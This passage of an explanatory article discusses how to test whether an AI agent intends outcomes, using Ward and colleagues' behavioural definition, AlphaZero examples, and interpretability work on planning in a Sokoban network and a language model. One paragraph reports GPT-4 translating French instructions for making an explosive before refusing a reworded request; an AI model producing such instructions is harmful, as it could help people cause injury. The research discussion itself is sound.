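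The behavioural definition still assumes that a utility function exists. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent plays optimally under every such change and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility. Chess engines satisfy neither condition. In a completely won position many moves are equally good, and AlphaZero may switch between them for no reason, which would count as evidence of intention under this definition.

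Fixing the result of the game inside AlphaZero would also be a misleading test. If a programmer made every final position and every estimate count as a win, all moves would have the same average value, and the search would follow the policy head's probabilities. The engine would probably still capture the queen, because the policy head learned from earlier searches that such captures are usually good. An observer could mistake this for proof that the engine wanted the queen for its own sake.

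A change to the situation may also give the agent new information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that the model intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Removing a queen from a chessboard has similar side effects, since it opens lines and changes which other pieces are safe.

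Editing the network's internal state might avoid disturbing the board. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI described an encouraging case on the podcast AXRP. He and others studied a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without any programmed search. Simple probes could predict its moves many steps ahead, and when researchers wrote a different plan into its internal state, the network carried it out. Arghal and colleagues had less success with their language model, whose choices changed only when they moved the goal in the activations of every layer at once.

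A plan shows what a network is about to do, but not why it chose that plan over another. Garriga-Alonso had hoped to find the scores a network uses to compare possible futures before it picks the best. A researcher could then change the final material while keeping the result the same, and see whether the score changed. He is now less sure that a network needs to compare futures so explicitly, and expects it to store short-term goals more like cached skills. A network with a skill for capturing queens might not store a value for the queen at all.
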